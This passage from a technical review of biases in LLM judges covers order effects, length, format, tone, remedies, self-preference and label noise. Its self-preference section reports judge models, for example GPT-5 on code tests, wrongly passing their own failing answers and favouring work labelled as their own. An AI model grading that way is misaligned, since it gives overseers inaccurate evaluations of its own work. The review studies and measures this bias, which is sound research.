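The perfect judge gets 100 − 100 = 0, and the careless one gets 70 − 30 = 40 points. Longer answers may also have more headings or examples, and this measure can't separate their effects from that of length. Editing an answer to change only its length can separate them. But adding thirty words of courtesy to the plain lift notice would also take it over its 40-word limit, so a judge would be right to mark it down.

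### Which answer comes first

In the swap test, a judge compares two answers, then compares them again in reverse order. When Zeng and colleagues ran the test on LLMBar in 2023, Falcon 180B chose the same answer in both orders on only 12% of pairs in one setting, where it explained its reasoning before choosing. Random guessing would give 50%, so Falcon was mostly choosing by position.

Judges differ in which position they favour. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs, choosing the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 pairs and leaned much less towards the second summary. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in 273 of its 329 changed verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini chose the first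 answer in 21 of 29 closely matched pairs. A judge's preference may therefore reverse with the task or prompt, so developers need to measure it on their own data.

The strongest recent judges have little order bias. On 439 pairs from preference datasets, Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of at most 6 points for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two judges from 2024 had excesses of 37 and 21 points.

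Small judges still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 534 JudgeBench pairs and found that 32% to 50% of verdicts changed. Chance variation can't explain this, because on a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping changed 19 to 47.

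Order bias can also return when developers adapt a model for judging. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges at the median, but all eight had an order bias, with an excess of up to 24 points. Two of them share a base model with Qwen3.8-27B, one of the judges that had almost no order bias.

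The choice of pairs affects these figures as much as the choice of judge. A version of the Bradley-Terry model with a term for order shows why:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(d + \delta)$$

Here $d$ is how much better the first answer is, and $\delta$ is the advantage of coming first. With $\delta = 0.4$, the first of two equal answers wins 60% of the time. If the first answer is much better, with $d = 3$, coming first raises its chance of winning only from 95% to 97%. The same judge will therefore look consistent on pairs with a clear winner and unreliable on close ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues for this reason that inconsistency is a poor measure of a judge's quality. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the same model won all ten reruns in both orders, but it was clearly the stronger one, so the result is little evidence about close pairs.

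Soumik's order test has a similar weakness. All five of his judges scored 0.04 or less, but the test puts the same text in both places, and a judge can easily recognise identical texts and call a tie. Order evidently did affect many of the verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave on real MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik swapped the order of each pair and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted, the share of ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o.

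### Order when a judge scores one answer

Order can matter even when the judge sees a single answer, because the prompt also lists the possible scores and the criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the descriptions of scores 1 to 5 so that each appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. When judging news summaries, gpt-oss-20b chose the first position 27.8% of the time and Gemma 3 27B chose the last 31.4% of the time, while gpt-oss-120b chose each of these positions close to 20% of the time.

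A two-option scale is the closest to a checklist's yes or no. On that scale, Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the bias, equals the difference between the shares of choices that went to each position. Gemma's average of 0.172 means it chose one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%. For gpt-oss-120b, the split was about 52% to 48%.

When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest change in average score was 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

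Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the usual order of score options and once with scores averaged over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, and in best-of-N each change would give the user a different answer. Some of these changes may come from ties rather than bias. With the usual order, a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 5, so two answers will often tie for first, and averaging can separate them.

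For yes-or-no checklists, the evidence is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B passed more criteria when it judged the whole checklist in one call than when it judged the same criteria in separate calls. The increase was larger for criteria early or midway through the list than for those near the end. The larger gpt-oss-20b changed much less. Because they did not shuffle the checklists, the kinds of criteria that tend to come first may explain part of the pattern.

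A developer might also save money by putting several answers in one prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which graded 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Reassigning the items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and on students' short answers. One model graded a student's correct answer as correct when the answer was alone in the prompt, but as only partly correct in two of three batches. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% of decisions changed.

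A measure of overall accuracy hardly changed, because gains on some items offset losses on others. Small shifts in scores can still move many items across a pass mark. In the model that Xie and Alanwar fitted, 4.5% of decisions change if the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in scores and half the items pass. On the easy task of deciding whether a review was favourable, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed. Grading one answer per call is therefore worth the extra calls when verdicts are hard.

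### Padding and completeness

In April 2026, Soumik published a test that separates length from completeness. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was meant to expand the other without adding facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. Another 25 pairs set a full answer, averaging 485 words, against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge assessing content should prefer the longer answer only in the second set, so preferring it in both would suggest a bias towards length.

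In the table, a positive length score means a preference for the longer answer, and a positive markdown score means a preference for formatted text. In the combined method, the judge rates the answers on five criteria and reasons step by step. It does this with the answers shown in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.

| Judge | Length score, plain prompt | Length score, combined method | Chose the full answer over the cut one | Markdown score, plain prompt |
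|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges favoured padding. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise answers while still recognising the complete ones, as a judge of content should. But its −0.12 on 50 pairs is a net difference of six pairs, which could easily be chance. The padded set is also flawed because in 16 pairs the text written as an expansion was shorter than the original, so a judge that preferred the longer answer in those pairs was preferring the original.

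None of the remedies in the table reliably reduced the preference for length. The combined method raised the length score for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the method's five criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, may reward elaboration. But step-by-step reasoning alone also raised GPT-4o's length score, from −0.04 to +0.26, so the criteria can't fully explain the increase.

The combined method did improve agreement with MT-Bench raters, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. But all three judges also shifted towards longer answers, which a developer who looked only at agreement would not notice.

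By late 2026, strong judges were penalizing padding. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo pad the better answer in 500 pairs on mathematics and science, and all five 2026 judges rejected the padded answer often enough to count as biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padding. Whether the newer judges' reaction is an error is debatable. The prompt told them to ignore length, but the better answers had been better because they were clearer and more coherent, and padding can reduce both qualities. A judge that follows Zeng and colleagues' rule against unrequested content would also mark padding down.

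Reward models can favor either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on school mathematics problems in which either the correct or the incorrect answer was the verbose one. It also tried a correction designed to cancel the length signal inside the model.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise: before / after | Correct answer verbose: before / after |
|---|---|---|
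| DeBERTa | 49.5% / 45.8% | 83.7% / 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% / 84.5% | 71.0% / 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% / 81.9% | 56.2% / 75.5% |

DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, favoured long answers, while Skywork-Qwen and AllenAI-Llama did better when the correct answer was concise. The correction greatly narrowed the gap for all three. It made Skywork-Qwen and AllenAI-Llama more accurate on the verbose answers, but left DeBERTa slightly below chance on both sets, apparently because DeBERTa had little ability to judge answers by anything other than length.

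### Format, tone and confidence

Format had the largest effects in Soumik's tests. He gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type, and averaged the results over both orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown (last column of the first table). Reasoning step by step lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both still strongly preferred markdown.

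Headings can make an answer easier to use, so Soumik compared the judges' preferences with people's. Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions in 30 pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it 97% of the time, Claude 83% and GPT-4o 53%. Two readers are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but Gemini's gap is large enough that this matters little. The preference also varied by topic. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no net preference in creative writing.

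A judge of instruction following is biased if it favors a particular format when the instruction doesn't mention one, even if people share that preference. If the instruction asks for a table or a list, format is a requirement and the judge should check it.

Tone had an even larger effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 judges were at least as biased by tone as the 2024 judges.

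The rewriting may have changed clarity as well as tone, and clarity was the original difference between the two answers. Some rewrites turned nearly every judge against the answer, while others turned almost none, which would be consistent with a few rewrites having damaged the text. No people judged the rewritten pairs, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from tone alone.

Confident wording can make judges less likely to choose an answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), adding phrases of strong certainty to the wrong answer made judges choose the correct one more often, because they preferred neutral wording. More capable judges changed fewer verdicts, including on instruction following.

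Invented citations had a similar effect on the decision models. Typical accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer carried a false citation, and fell to 41% when the better answer did. Distrusting a citation can be sensible, especially when it is implausible, as some of these were. But if only the worse answers had carried citations, this distrust would have looked like better judgment, so a fair test puts the feature on each answer in turn.

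### What the remedies remove

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes a constant advantage for one position. Suppose the first answer is slightly better, with $d = 0.5$, but the judge strongly favours whichever answer comes first, with $\delta = 2$. The judge gives the better answer a probability of 0.92 when it comes first and 0.18 when it comes second. Comparing the two verdicts would give a tie, but the average probability is 0.55, which favours the better answer. For the typed decision models, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

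A system that has only verdicts needs a rule for handling conflicts between them. Soumik recorded conflicts as ties, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 11.1 points on LLMBar, where a tie counts as wrong. A developer making preference pairs could instead discard the conflicts, which leaves less data but adds no wrong labels.

Judging each pair in both orders also doubles the number of calls. Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the second call by using a judge's internal activations in one order to predict whether its verdict would change in the other. Given one pair whose verdict changed and one whose verdict didn't, their predictor rated the first as more likely to change between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge. This may help to choose which pairs to check twice, but it requires access to the model's internals.

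When a prompt lists score options, shuffling the options and averaging the scores reduces order effects, as swapping does. Xu and colleagues found that, among judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain in agreement with people that ten orders gave. Shuffling helps less when answers are judged in batches. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, 52% to 60% of the changed decisions remained after a majority vote over nine orders of the same batch, because each answer was still judged alongside the same other answers.

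Explicit rules work better when they state what to judge than when they forbid a bias. Telling judges to ignore the order of the score options left Xu and colleagues' measure of order bias at 99% of its original level, while showing two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it to 66%. Zeng and colleagues' Rules prompt made GPT-4 clearly more accurate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs but raised its positional agreement on them only from 89% to 91%.

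Statistical control corrects results after the judge has given its verdicts. For length, the usual approach fits a model such as

$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(q_1 - q_2 + \phi\,\Delta L)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the strengths of the models that wrote the answers, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on this judge. Setting $\Delta L$ to 0 estimates how often each model would win if the answers were equally long. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), such a correction made model rankings harder to manipulate by padding and brought them closer to rankings from users' votes. *DIAL* (2026) takes a similar approach to order, by including it in the paired-comparison model.

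This leaves the individual verdicts unchanged, so it can correct a ranking of models but not the labels in a training set. If longer answers in the data really do meet more requirements, $\phi$ absorbs some of that merit, and the correction removes it along with the bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes research arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

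Panels of judges cancel biases that point in different directions, so a judge that favours the first score option could offset one that favours the last. But a majority vote among Soumik's five judges would keep the preference for markdown, because four of them share it strongly. Lukassen and colleagues found that even judges of different kinds change their verdicts on the same prompts. They estimated how prone each prompt was to a changed verdict, separately for the decision models and the 2026 judges, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95. The errors that Peng and colleagues found on single requirements overlapped much less, so a panel may be more useful for checking requirements than for resisting misleading style.

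### A judge can be consistent and wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer would have 100% positional agreement without using the instruction at all. Of the two lift notices, it would pick the polished 30-word one over the plain 16-word one in either order. Its accuracy would be the share of pairs in which the correct answer is longer, which could be 70% on one test and 0% on another.

If we leave out ties, a verdict that changes after a swap is right in one order and wrong in the other. Average accuracy over both orders is therefore

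$$\text{accuracy} = A\,c + \frac{1-A}{2}$$

where $A$ is positional agreement and $c$ is the accuracy on pairs where the verdict stays the same. At Falcon's 12% agreement, accuracy must lie between 44% and 56%. At 100% agreement, it can be anything from 0% to 100%. Low agreement rules out a good judge, but high agreement doesn't establish one.

A judge's verdicts can be stable when the responses are swapped and still often be wrong. SteamSHP, the preference model that Zeng and colleagues tested, had 88.8% positional agreement and 31.1% accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which implies that only about 29% of its stable verdicts were correct. Shaik and colleagues' small judges did better on JudgeBench. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, 60% to 69% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 47% to 51% on the others. Keeping only the stable verdicts would remove many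 that were about as accurate as guesses, but at least three in ten of the rest would still be wrong.

A judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would pass any test that rewards unchanged verdicts. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) therefore adds tests in which the score should fall. The judges it tests score answers to questions about images. Harmless edits moved GPT-5.1's scores by only 4% to 13% of the largest possible change. But when the question and the image were both blank, its scores fell by only 20% of the possible amount, even though it had nothing to check the answer against.

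The same method works for text. With "no apology" deleted from the manager's instruction, both lift notices meet every requirement. A judge that preferred the plain notice because it followed the instruction should now have much less reason to prefer it. The judge that always picks the longer answer returns the same verdict.

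## Judges' preference for their own answers

Developers often have a model judge its own answers, or those of a close relative. Suppose the judge wrote the polished lift notice itself and now passes it on all three requirements, despite the apology. When a judge rates its own answers highly, there are three possible explanations:

- The answers are better than the alternatives.
- The judge is lenient and would overlook an apology in any model's notice.
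- The judge favours itself and overlooks an apology more often in its own notices than in other models' notices.

A judge shows self-preference only when it favours its own answer without justification, as in the last case. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers to separate this from justified preference. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but much of that preference was justified. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on tasks where the judge had itself done badly, so those tasks are the best place to look for bias.

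### Counting undeserved passes

In April 2026, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in judges that check one requirement at a time. They divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models:

$$R_J = \frac{F(J,J)}{\text{average of } F(J,G) \text{ over all unrelated models } G}$$

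Here $F(J,G)$ is the share of model $G$'s failed requirements that judge $J$ marks as met. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated.

If a judge wrongly passes 30 of every 100 failures of its own and 20 of every 100 by unrelated models, its ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. A judge that wrongly passes 60 of every 100 in both cases is very lenient, but its ratio is 1. The calculation uses only requirements that an answer fails, so a judge gets no penalty for rightly passing its own good work.

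The ratio does not show how many mistakes a judge makes. On IFEval, whose requirements a program can check, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of other models', a ratio of 1.03. A judge that passes nearly every answer can barely favour its own. Even if Gemma had passed all of its own failures, the ratio would have been only 1.04.

The table shows the ratios for seven of the twelve judges, with 95% confidence intervals.

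| Judge | IFEval | Code | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
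| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only those of Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B differ significantly from 1. Strong models fail few of the requirements, so their ratios are based on few cases. GPT-5 failed 32 requirements and, as a judge, wrongly passed seven of those failures. If it had wrongly passed five, its ratio would have been about 1.05 instead of 1.47. The eleven ratios above 1 together suggest that judges favor their own answers, but the results aren't independent because the judges all graded the same answers.

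The code results come from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Each hidden test serves as a requirement, and the judge decides whether the program would pass it. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models.

A ratio of 20 may overstate favouritism, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.07–12.80) and 12.33 against Qwen3 235B (6.45–39.00). The difficulty of spotting mistakes therefore seems to explain much of the original ratio, but not all of it.

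All the intervals for code are probably too narrow. The team computed them by resampling individual verdicts as if they were independent, but the 5,685 tests belong to only 177 problems. One faulty program can fail dozens of tests, and a judge that misreads the program may wrongly pass many of them.

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are matters of judgment that no program can check, so the gold labels are the majority verdicts of five judges from different model families. Pombal and colleagues also measured how much self-preference changed each model's overall score, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, which could change the order of the leading models.

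Self-preference probably doesn't account for all of Gemma's 10.9 points, because six other judges gave Gemma 3 4B between 3 and 5 points too many. Five of the twelve judges gave themselves slightly too few points. However, the method may understate some judges' bias, because models from their own families helped to set the gold labels. When the team left each judge's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

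Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals. It was no stronger on instruction-following criteria than on accuracy criteria, which fits the modest ratios on IFEval.

### Comparing judges on the same answer

Without gold labels, researchers can compare how different judges rate the same answer. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show why this works better than comparing one judge's ratings of different answers. They had judges from four model families compare answers by every pair of families. If $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge family $j$ gives to answers by family $c$, then

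$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how good family $c$'s answers are in general, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support they get from judge $j$ in particular. For family $f$, comparing the judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three gives $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$. This mixes quality with bias, so judges from families that write well look biased. Comparing the judge's support for its own family with the other three judges' support for the same family gives $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the quality term drops out.

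How much a judge appears to favour its own model family depends heavily on the baseline. The Qwen 2.5 judge gave its own family's answers an average support of 0.620 and other families' answers 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.497 and the others 0.501, so it appeared neutral. But the other judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 and Yi's only 0.421. Compared with those judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 0.076. By this measure, the judges from all four families favoured their own, by between 0.034 and 0.084.

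In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used the same idea with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did (1.18–1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was about half as large.

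These comparisons remove differences in quality, but judges can still disagree about what counts as quality. A model that values caution will write cautious answers and rank them highly, and it might rank another model's cautious answer just as highly. Preferring caution may be defensible on an open medical question. But when an instruction sets a requirement that a program can check, a judge that passes a failing answer is wrong. The IFEval results are therefore more relevant to instruction following, even though they are less conclusive.

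### Recognition, difficulty and familiarity

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognises them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They showed each model (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) two summaries of a news article, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

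GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both exceeded 90% accuracy at recognising their own summaries after fine-tuning on 500 examples. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models fine-tuned for unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can show that recognition and preference change together, but not that one causes the other. Fine-tuning a model to identify the summary it wrote may also teach it to pick that summary when asked which is better. They also had no gold labels for quality, so they couldn't tell how much of the preference was deserved.

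Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are more sceptical. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote almost at random on its answers, and will then often choose its own wrong one. To separate such uncertainty from favouritism, they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measure the difference:

$$\Delta = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

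Here $s_J(a,b)$ is the probability that judge $J$ chooses answer $a$ over answer $b$. The judge's own wrong answer is $o_J$, the other model's wrong answer is $o_K$, and $o_R$ is the better answer each is compared with. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer over $o_R$ 60% of the time and the other model's 55% of the time, only 5 percentage points depend on who wrote the wrong answer.

The team repeated four earlier studies with this control and found that uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, no self-preference remained. GPT-4 chose its own summary a little less than half the time when that summary was the worse one, but it chose other models' worse summaries about 18 to 23 percentage points more often. The gold labels came from GPT-5, so they may be biased too. The finding on these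 summaries undercuts the claim that GPT-4 unfairly favoured its own, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning for recognition strengthened the preference.

Judges also varied widely around the average of 89.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 points of that remained after the control. Qwen2.5-72B did so 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 points remained. Each result comes from fewer than 60 questions, but larger models tended to show more bias across the study. This trend makes the high ratios Pombal and colleagues found for GPT-5 on code less surprising.

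The control can show that authorship matters beyond the difficulty of the question, but not why. One possible reason is that the judge and the writer share a misunderstanding. On JudgeBench, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had particular trouble spotting its own mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this explanation by using only replacement responses that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, although less precise.

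Familiar wording is another possible cause. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, judges assigned a probability of about 0.50 to each token in their own family's answers and 0.25 in other families' answers. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This result is a correlation, since the team did not reword any answers to test whether the verdicts changed.

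Pombal and colleagues found less support for familiarity and more for recognition. On code, the combined ratio for nine open models was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of programs. It was 1.88 for programs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those of its programs it did not identify. On IFEval, recognition made little difference, with ratios of 1.16 for identified answers and 1.09 for the others. The two explanations are hard to separate because predictable wording may be what lets a judge identify its own work.

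### What happens when the judge is told who wrote an answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues changed the stated author of an answer while keeping the answer the same. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The same models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same sentences, a judge could not recognise its own selections by their writing style.

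In the first part, the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 points lower. Most of these gaps disappeared once the team accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. Excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06).

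This result is weak evidence against self-preference in ordinary judging, because the design removes the style that might trigger it. Individual judges also may not have been neutral, even though the average effect was near zero. When the team let the effect differ between judges, it varied widely, although the average was still not significant.

In the second part, Chae and colleagues took pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. The judge then rated each selection again twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". Scores averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. Six judges both raised their scores for the first label and lowered them for the second. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for the first label, and GPT-5.5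 only lowered its scores for the second.

Because each selection appeared under both labels, the label must have caused the difference. The actual author made almost no difference, but matching the pairs on the judge's earlier scores largely ensured this. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can favour work labelled as its own, but not that judges identify their own work without a label.

The effect also depends on the criterion being scored. When the team repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

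Two other studies give mixed results on labels. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the names on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary with their own label on one of two news datasets, but not clearly on the other. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the real model names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. One possible reason is that judges don't recognize a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as their own, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

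### Reducing self-preference

A developer can easily leave out labels that identify the author, but a judge may still favour its own answers without them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, published in April 2026, tested a different way of asking for the verdict. They first measured the bias of 20 models on answers to 100 everyday instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the team treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. The bias is then

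$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho$ is how often a judge chooses its own answer over an equally good one in both orders, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is how often it chooses a designated answer in both orders when neither is its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three were close to zero.

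Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline uses each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so a preference for long answers averages out. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself. The answers in a pair may also differ in quality, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer.

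Their remedy has the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then takes the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the four strongly biased judges they tested. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, while the bias of the other three fell by less than 20% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a single overall verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

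On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked an answer against a list of requirements, even though the pairwise judges received the same requirements and saw each pair in both orders. Comparing two answers directly may make it easier for a judge to recognise and favour its own. Scoring each answer as a whole produced about as much bias as the checklist, so avoiding direct comparison seems to matter more than judging each requirement separately. Pombal and colleagues left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of this comparison because of the cost.

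A judge from another model family is safer than one from the same family. On code, GPT-5's ratio for answers by gpt-oss-120b, also from OpenAI, was 11.91. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b judging GPT-5's answers was 8.95, so replacing either model with the other as judge would leave much of the problem in place.

A panel limits the influence of any one judge. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different families. On code, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, most of the ratios also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

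GPT-5 had one of the five votes, and a wrong pass needed three. The remaining 4.18 therefore probably reflects mistakes that are hard for any judge to spot, more than GPT-5's bias towards its own answers. The five judges also tended to pass the same failures, which a majority vote can't correct. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

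The evidence conflicts on whether longer reasoning reduces judges' preference for their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects once they controlled for uncertainty, with more bias in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that switching Claude Sonnet 4.5 from default settings to low reasoning effort raised its accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to 1.56 (1.15–2.08).

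A judge's ratio can rise as its judging improves, if it eliminates a larger share of its errors on other models' answers than on its own. A judge that wrongly passes 3% of its own failures and 1% of other models' has a ratio of 3, but it catches far more failures than a judge that passes 60% of both and has a ratio of 1.

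## Random errors in preference labels

Order bias and self-preference push a judge's verdicts in a particular direction. Judges also make random errors, whose probability doesn't depend on the question or the answers once the correct verdict is fixed. A judge with only random errors might wrongly prefer the polished lift notice to the plain one in 20% of runs, and choose the wrong answer equally often on every other pair, however close the two answers are. The flip rate, $\varepsilon$, is the share of preference pairs whose label is the wrong way round.

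Random flips are easy to analyse, and an experimenter can create them by reversing some labels at random in a clean dataset. They therefore give a baseline for how much harm errors do, although no real judge's errors are spread this evenly.

### How flips weaken the signal

Suppose that, without errors, a label would favour answer $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $p$. With flips, a label can favour $y_1$ because the correct label did and survived, or because the correct label favoured $y_2$ and flipped:

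$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the observed probability of preferring $y_1$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so its margin above one half shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the observed probability stays above one half, and enough labels will still show the right order.

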